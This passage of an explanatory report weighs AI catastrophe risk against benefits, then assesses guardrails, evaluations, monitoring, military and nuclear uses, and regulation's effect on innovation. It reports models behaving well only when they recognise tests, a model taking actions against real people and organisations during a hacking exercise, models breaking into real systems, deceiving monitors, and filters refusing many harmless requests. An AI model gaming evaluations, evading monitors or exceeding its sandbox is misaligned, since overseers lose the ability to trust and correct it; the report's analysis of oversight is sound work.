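In the model, caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk only if AI doesn't reduce the death rate. With unlimited income and the middle assumption about its value, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because all future generations would live longer too. The calculation compares using AI with never using it, so it doesn't show that people should take the risk now. If they could have the same medical benefits 20 years later at a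 much lower risk, most of the case for accepting the higher risk would disappear, and Jones notes that it may be best to wait.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on learning before adopting

Waiting can also teach people how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can each switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have switched won't be able to go back.

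Each year without a disaster gives people more reason to think there won't be one. Suppose they start by believing there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, the disaster would occur at a rate of about 10 per cent a year. After 10 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent, and after 20 years to about 3 per cent. Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up later.

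A technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption if the potential damage is large. A more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, and when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a short delay gives up little of that benefit.

In the model, people learn equally fast however few industries use the technology. This assumption is doubtful for AI agents, because companies discovered many of the agents' failures by running them. If learning requires use, people learn less from a very slow start, and small, reversible trials look better than either a full roll-out or a ban.

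Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. For example, a social media platform may profit from AI-made disinformation that harms democracy. The best remedy in the model is a tax that differs between industries. If that isn't practical, the government can still help by banning the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm until a disaster looks unlikely.

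### Whether faster growth can be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that because some dangerous technologies already exist, standing still is not safe, although people who want to slow technology down often assume it is. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. Long-term survival requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero, and faster progress could get people through the dangerous period sooner.

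Wealth could also reduce risk. Poor societies accept risky technologies because they badly need the income, while richer ones can afford to give up more of it for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall as societies grow richer. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have also proposed it for pollution.

In the paper's main example, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years of risk. This small gain would disappear if the leap brought a one-off risk of more than about 1.1 per cent that slower progress would have avoided.

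The result is strongest for state risks. For step risks, faster progress can help, hurt or make no difference. The result also assumes that governments regulate well, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that it is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. The calculation assumes that everything speeds up equally, but they accept that encouraging vaccines and discouraging pathogen engineering may do more good than speeding up everything. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

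Rivalry is the main reason to doubt that wealth will bring safety. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites a commenter on an early draft who objected that countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI and reaches a similarly bleak result. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when competitors choose to deploy, because each would suffer it whoever caused it.

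### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure ageing as well as disease. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, a launch raises their life expectancy whenever the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies

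(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true of any risk below 97 per cent. If the superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Like the table above, this compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, his basic rule has almost the same form as Binder's, but Binder counts the loss from waiting as a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, while Bostrom counts it as each person's own chance of dying, about 2.5 per cent a year. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. With Binder's figure, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk is about 1 per cent. With Bostrom's, it is after about nine years, when the risk is still about 19 per cent. Both calculations use the same launch risks, so the whole difference comes from whether the aim is to protect humanity's future or the people now alive.

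Bostrom says openly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he considers only existing people. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of the paper thought he should have given this assumption more prominence because the conclusion depends on it, and someone replied that it was in the title. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls the push to accelerate AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

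A more detailed version of Bostrom's analysis assumes that safety research progresses fastest just after AGI first exists, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This plan needs a developer willing and able to stop when competition is most intense. He estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so a longer pause would require cooperation. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

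### Disputed inputs

The models' answers depend on assumptions that are mostly guesses. Jones calls his yearly extinction risks "completely made up". In the simple test, justifying the risk would require centuries of benefits under Paul Christiano's rough estimate of even odds, and none under Yann LeCun's view that there is nothing to fear.

Averaging such views can hide the best option, which may be to test before launching. Suppose the one-off risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, and AI would remove 2 percentage points of other risk over 20 years. Launching without knowing which is true adds about 3 points of risk on average. With a perfect test, people could launch only in the safe case, which would reduce risk by almost 1 point on average. Such a test would be valuable even though it wouldn't make the AI any safer, but no real test is that reliable.

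Analysts can also easily count the same danger twice or not at all. If someone uses AI to create a pandemic, the deaths could count as biological risk or as AI risk. An analyst who leaves them out of AI risk but credits AI with detecting outbreaks will make AI look safer than it is.

### Losses that people can and cannot undo

The simple test treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose the other disasters would each kill a tenth of humanity, while the AI disaster would kill everyone. AI would then take about 200 years, rather than about 20, to prevent as many expected deaths as its one-off risk adds. Counting future generations would lengthen this further, because humanity can recover from a terrible pandemic but not from extinction.

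Jones deliberately treats a certainty that 10 per cent of people will die as no better or worse than a 10 per cent chance that everyone will, since each person faces the same odds. He acknowledges that many people disagree and that their view would justify more caution. They seem right if we also count the people who would otherwise have been born.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A favourable total can also hide losses for some people. In Jones's model, poor people have more reason to gamble on AI than rich people, because extra income would improve their lives more. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they may not live until a later one. But a poor country gains from early AI only if the benefits reach it, and the evidence discussed earlier on flood warnings and software patches suggests they often arrive late.

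The people who decide whether to launch a new model are also rarely those with the most to lose. A company's shareholders may collect much of the profit, while the whole world shares the risk. A launch with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would mean 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. The patients in Bostrom's surgery analogy choose whether to have the operation, but nearly everyone exposed to this risk has had no say in it.

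### Separate sums for separate systems

These calculations usually treat AI as one thing that people either accept or reject. In the first example, AI removed 0.1 percentage points of risk a year and added a one-off risk of 2 per cent. Suppose specialised tools, such as forecasting models and outbreak detectors, provide 0.03 points of that benefit and add almost no risk, while frontier models provide the other 0.07 points and add nearly all of the risk. The specialised tools are then worth having immediately, but the frontier models take about 29 years to remove as much risk as they added. The combined figure of 20 years is too long for the specialised tools and too short for the frontier models.

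Specialised tools can also strengthen the case for delaying frontier models. Bostrom accepts that if medicine greatly slowed ageing without a superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safer launch. For the same reason, anyone weighing the risk of a new frontier model against its benefit should count only the protection it adds to what existing systems provide.

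## Whether guardrails on models and their use work, and what they cost

The risk a frontier model adds depends partly on its guardrails. A guardrail is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the useful work it blocks, but companies rarely publish figures for both. Most of the measurements below come from the companies that built the models.

### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can leave texts about making pathogens or attacking computers out of the training data so that the model learns less about them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with cyberattack material before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases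 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, so anyone who downloads it for an attack still gets a far better tool than K3. One company's restraint also achieves less when its rivals don't copy it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 per cent by Moonshot's count.

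Filtering probably did so little because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. It evidently didn't ruin K3.1 Pro for ordinary work. The model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. By early December it led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Filtering may still have made the model worse for people who test their own software for flaws.

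Dangerous biology should be easier to separate, because most users never need it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered such material out of models' training data and found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. But these models had about 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion, and a much larger model may work out more of what the filter removed.

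### Refusing and filtering requests

Many developers back up a model's trained refusals with a separate filter that reads requests and answers and blocks the suspicious ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested such a filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to trick a model from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The filtered model refused 0.38 percentage points more harmless requests and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), needed far less computing power and refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

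As with outbreak alerts, most refusals can be mistaken even at that low rate, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are dangerous, and a filter stops 95 of them while refusing 0.05 per cent of the rest. It would refuse about 5,000 harmless requests, so 98 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. These mistakes do much less harm than a serious attack would, but they mostly affect biologists and security staff, whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to stop.

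*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei lists Anthropic's biological safeguards among the steps that were "very costly to us commercially". He also said the company had blocked what may have been attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. He gave no figure for the cost, and nobody outside the company can tell how far those attempts would otherwise have got.

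Filters also work only when they are switched on. Anthropic's contractors held 133 million chats with its models while the bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are less likely than strangers to want a weapon, but an exception made for them can still cover a very large number of chats.

### Staged access

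Staged access under Project Glasswing helped large software companies find many more flaws, but everyone else has to wait, including independent researchers and small organisations with no way to join. The developer also gives up sales, and Amodei counts the delayed release of Mythos among Anthropic's costly decisions.

Defenders' head start can be short. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. If defenders need nine months to repair the flaws a new model finds, and an open model catches up in six, attackers have three months to find flaws that defenders haven't yet fixed. Restricting access to the new model for longer wouldn't help, because its developer doesn't control the open one.

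### Why open-weight release limits later controls

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can correct a mistake after release by tightening a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it.

| Guardrail | What happens to it once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | It stays in place and is the hardest safeguard to strip out |
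| Training the model to refuse | A skilled user can undo it |
| Filtering requests and answers | It works only where the person running the model keeps it on |
| Staged access | It ends |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | It covers only people who use the company's own service |
| Testing | It can inform the decision to release but can't reverse it |

Developers of open-weight models need to do more before release. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing what a model could do if somebody retrained it for harm, because testing the original version provides little information about an altered one.

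The features of open weights that weaken control also bring benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. Researchers can examine the model's internals without asking permission, and no foreign government can switch it off. These benefits can easily outweigh the risk for a model with modest abilities, but the decision gets harder as open models become more capable.

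### Testing before release

Before releasing a model, a developer gives it dangerous or difficult tasks under controlled conditions to see what it can do. Success at a task shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more time.

The strongest models now succeed too often on some tests for evaluators to measure their limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks alone. An earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview had a similar problem. METR estimated that the model could complete half of all tasks that take a person at least 16 hours,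 but the plausible range was 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

These tests don't delay a release much. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days. METR (2026) disclosed that it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and that Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Longer tests with less help from the developer would be more useful, though they would cost more.

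Testing can also do harm. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Testers need to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, so the test environment has to contain the harmful actions that the safeguards would have prevented.

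### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. A model with this ability can pass tests without being safe, by behaving well only when it notices one. This matters most for tests of whether a model behaves well, but a model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

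Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous tendency, and a test passes every safe model and catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 per cent. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 18 per cent of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance only to 8.4 per cent. The pass looks the same in both cases, so a company that doesn't know how often its model recognises tests can't know how much a pass lowers the chance of danger.

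In a March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misalignment was very low. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

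Ordinary use is a good check because the model is less likely to treat it as a test. But this evidence is available only after release, which is too late to prevent a first disaster. Developers can make tests more realistic and look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, though it may do so without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

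### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and did not think Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected the risk if it had been higher.

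*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026, in Japanese) describes how Anthropic used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade monitoring inside the company. METR objected that the benchmark left out some kinds of deception, including persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which had since occurred in real incidents. Other incidents resembled a kind of hidden misalignment that Anthropic's report had called unlikely. METR had also seen examples missing from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

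A low rating based on limited capabilities will become inaccurate as models improve, but one based on good safeguards might stay accurate for longer. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The July rating may therefore already be out of date.

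The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. Allowing such criticism is a mildly reassuring sign of the company's openness, but it doesn't make the safeguards any better.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring catches some of what earlier guardrails miss. Software reads a model's conversations or an agent's actions and either stops a suspicious action immediately or flags it for later review. Stopping the action prevents harm but interrupts legitimate work when the software is wrong. Later review avoids these interruptions but comes too late to prevent harm such as the deletion of a database.

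Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which the models had broken into real systems. It then found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them without finding any further case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for nearly 80 people.

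Companies therefore use AI to monitor AI. This is much cheaper, but the monitoring model may share the weaknesses of the model it checks, especially if the same company trained both. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may struggle to verify such oversight. METR reports that outside testers who spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 found several new weaknesses.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A company can't look for someone planning an attack without also processing the conversations of people asking about their health or their marriage. Short storage periods and strict limits on which staff can read a flagged conversation limit that loss, but they make a slow attack harder to reconstruct.

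### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth incident while collecting material for METR, which slightly supports giving outsiders access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices and can see roughly what its own risk assessors see. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, details of how its models are built.

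METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic had something removed and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

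These limits mattered in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if one worries about a race. But readers must then trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is still an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

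Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and a public employer, while METR has a contract with the company it examines. Another weakness is that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates its models. Anthropic says that government or a pooled fund should eventually pay for such work, but neither source of money exists yet. The six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal tools also can't watch everything. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

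### Human review and automation bias

Many organisations promise that a person will check what AI recommends. The share of mistakes that get through is

*e* × *m*

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *m* is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, one decision in 100 goes wrong. If the reviewer usually accepts the advice and misses four fifths, it is four in 100, and review has achieved very little.

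People often accept a machine's advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, assessing 46 per cent of scans correctly compared with 82 per cent when it was right. The gap was larger for inexperienced radiologists, who assessed 20 per cent correctly with wrong suggestions and 80 per cent with right ones.

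People also rely too much on AI outside medicine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Most participants were not soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, so the result may not apply to military command. Still, it suggests that a short introductory course could increase over-reliance.

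Reviewers do better when they have to think before accepting an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people do this, such as having them decide before they saw the advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but people liked the most effective ones least. Thinking first also takes longer, and organisations often adopt AI to save time.

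### The Minab strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 brought these problems into public view. Maven, a military AI system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

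Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts could all be partly true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, software could have processed the record correctly and still recommended the school as a target. A reviewer looking at the same record would have approved it. Human review can catch such an error only if the reviewer has other information, such as a recent photograph, and time to look at it. One team reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, and ten teams sharing the work would have about 14 minutes. The number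 of reviewers isn't public.

Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can say whether the children would have lived if the military had not used AI. Armies bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated intelligence long before AI existed. But a system that multiplies the number of strikes will also multiply such errors, unless checking targets becomes faster without becoming less reliable.

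### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

In November 2026 António Guterres told the UN Security Council that putting AI into nuclear command systems would invite catastrophe, and that only human beings should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua. Part of the case for human control is statistical. If the chance of a real nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once every ten years, only about one alarm in 275 would be real. Even if AI made false alarms 100 times rarer, almost three quarters of alarms would still be false.

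Developers would have to train AI on simulated nuclear wars because there are no real ones to learn from, and nobody could check how well the simulations match a real attack. A mistaken launch can't be undone, and the other side's systems might respond before anyone could explain the mistake.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The case shows the value of having somebody who can doubt the machine for reasons its designers hadn't considered, though it doesn't prove that people are reliable, since another officer might have decided differently.

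In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin warned that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond to a nuclear attack, and proposed an automated system with responses decided in advance. Their concern is legitimate, but submarines that can survive a first strike address it with less danger. A country that has them doesn't have to launch within minutes, so it gains little from automating the decision.

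It is harder to say how far AI should stay from the launch decision. A model that helps analysts sort satellite images might spot a false alarm sooner and give a leader more time. It might also produce a confident warning that a frightened leader accepts out of automation bias, which would make the human decision a formality. Requiring a person to give the order is therefore not enough unless that person also has sensor evidence that no AI has interpreted and advisers who are free to disagree with the model.

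## What safety rules have done to innovation

Developers can drop a voluntary guardrail when it becomes expensive, but not one required by law, which is why safety advocates want laws and many companies fear them. Hardly any AI safety law has been in force long enough for economists to measure its effect on innovation, so the best evidence comes from rules on pollution, privacy, employment and finance.

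### How a rule can slow innovation or help it

A company launches a product if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, model how a rule changes that decision. In slightly simplified form, the company now launches only if

*R* − *d* > *C* + *k*

Here *R* is the expected revenue, *C* is the cost of development, *k* is the cost of complying, and *d* is any revenue lost because of the rule, for example because the company can no longer sell its users' data. Suppose a developer expects three products to bring in €80,000, €150,000 and €900,000, and each costs €60,000 to build. Without the rule, it launches all three. If the rule adds €40,000 of legal work to each product, it drops the €80,000 one. Compliance costs are often much the same for small and large products, so they favour large firms, a complaint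 David Sacks made about audits. And if nobody can predict which products will succeed, some of the dropped ones would have become hits.

Delay costs AI companies more than most, because their products go out of date so quickly. A three-month review takes up 2.5 per cent of the life of a drug that sells for ten years, but a quarter of the life of a model that a successor replaces after one. (The loss is much smaller if the rule holds up successors and rivals for just as long.)

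An unclear rule can do more damage than a strict one. Suppose a start-up expects to earn €400,000 from a product before compliance costs, and a vague law might cost it either €100,000 or €1 million, with equal odds. The average cost is €550,000, so the start-up drops the product. If officials had told it in advance which figure applied, there would have been a 50% chance that it went ahead and made €300,000.

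A clear standard helps innovators by removing doubt. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that stable rules attract foreign investment, and buyers may trust a regulated product more. A rule can also push engineers to look for safer designs that no customer was paying for, an idea economists have been testing for more than 30 years.

### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Nearly all economists believed the opposite, since a company that could profit by polluting less would presumably be doing so already. Porter replied that companies miss such opportunities. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that has to cut it may spend less on chemicals and waste disposal.

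*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes three forms of the Porter hypothesis. The weak form holds that well-designed rules lead companies to innovate. The strong form holds that this innovation often gains companies more than the rule costs them. If a rule costs a factory €1 million a year and leads to a redesign that saves €300,000, the case fits the weak form but not the strong one. The narrow form holds that flexible rules, such as a tax on emissions, encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

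Economists have suggested several reasons why a company might need a rule to make it invest. Managers put off investments that cost money now and pay back later. A company may also hold back because rivals would copy its cleaner technology, in which case every company invests too little until a rule requires them all to invest.

The weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental regulation spurs innovation, has held up fairly well. In one early study, a 1 per cent rise in industries' spending on pollution control was associated with a 0.15 per cent rise in research spending, but not with more patents overall. Later studies that counted only environmental patents found more of them under stricter rules. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which combines 58 papers, also found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation, particularly when the rules are flexible.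 Some of that innovation may replace other kinds. Stricter rules on American paper mills, for instance, seem to have shifted investment from productivity to pollution control.

The evidence for the strong form is weaker. A survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries found that stricter rules led to environmental innovation, which improved business performance, but the rules' direct harm to performance was larger, so the net effect was negative. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, pooled over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect, though positive effects were more common in studies of whole regions or countries than in studies of firms. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong form. That reading seems generous, and the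 result counts at least as much against the claim that environmental rules reliably ruin competitiveness.

Porter's reasoning applies to AI when unsafe behaviour is also a defect that customers dislike. An agent that cheats on a software test leaves its owner with a broken program, so a duty to reduce cheating could produce a better product. By contrast, refusing to help with a biological weapon saves the developer nothing, and the filter that blocks such requests uses computing power. The strong form of Porter's hypothesis is plausible for rules about reliability but much less so for rules about misuse.

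### Data protection and venture investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to get informed consent for much of the personal data they collect and lets authorities fine them up to 4 per cent of their global revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the change. The published version covers January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from INFORMS, the association that publishes the paper's journal.

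The 26 per cent fall is relative to American deals, so an American boom could produce it even if European deals rose. If European deals rose from 100 to 110 a month while American deals rose from 100 to 149, Europe would be down 26 per cent by this measure. But the researchers found a similar gap between the EU and the rest of the world, which makes an American boom a less likely explanation.

The pattern within Europe also suggests that the law was responsible. Deals fell by about 31 per cent for ventures that relied heavily on data and by 30.3 per cent for ventures up to three years old. The researchers attribute this to higher costs and to uncertainty about what counted as compliance, since each country's authority might enforce the law differently. The effect was largest in the first six months, which fits the second explanation, because uncertainty should fade as companies learn what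 regulators want.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a later study, accounts better for other differences between Europe and America. It compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, on both sides of the Atlantic, which removes anything that affected all European ventures equally. In Europe's data-dependent industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2 per cent in relative terms. American investors also led fewer rounds, perhaps because they found it harder to judge a start-up's legal position from abroad.

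Jia and Wagman acknowledged support from the NET Institute, and Wagman also from Data Catalyst. The more important limit is that a lost deal is not always a loss to society, since some of these ventures may have planned to use data in ways the law was meant to stop. The researchers also did not put a value on the privacy that Europeans gained.

AI start-ups also depend on data and outside money, so a vague AI law could well deter their investors. The study is a poor guide to frontier labs, because they can afford lawyers and have many investors to choose from.

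### The apps that disappeared

Janßen and colleagues report larger effects in a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps left around the time GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2 per cent. The apps that left had accounted for only about 3.3 per cent of usage, but the apps that never appeared may be a greater loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, so developers seem to have abandoned future hits almost as often as future failures. The researchers estimate, using a model of the market, that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

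The researchers couldn't find a group unaffected by the law to compare these numbers against. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, because it covers anyone with users in the EU. But the figures would look much the same if something else had removed apps worldwide.

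Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google's own removal of old apps, rather than GDPR, caused the decline. Google announced new technical requirements for apps in December 2017, and in 2018 it began removing outdated ones on a large scale for the first time in its store's ten years. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day about two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that didn't (29.7 against 15.6 per cent). But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so either explanation could account for that gap.

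The evidence on new apps is stronger, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. Google's clear-out can't explain that drop, though a maturing market might. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of GDPR and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law evidently reduced the number of apps in Europe, though probably by far less than a third.

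Small companies that build products on someone else's AI model resemble app developers in that there are many of them and nobody knows which will succeed. A burdensome rule could prevent a lot of useful tools from being built without anyone noticing. Frontier models are different because the cost of computing power already keeps nearly everyone from developing them.

### French companies with 49 employees

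When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to measure how regulation affects patenting.

The study found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, the threshold at which new duties apply. Companies of different sizes differ in many other ways, so the study also examined what happened when demand grew in a company's export markets. Companies usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because growth would have brought the new duties.

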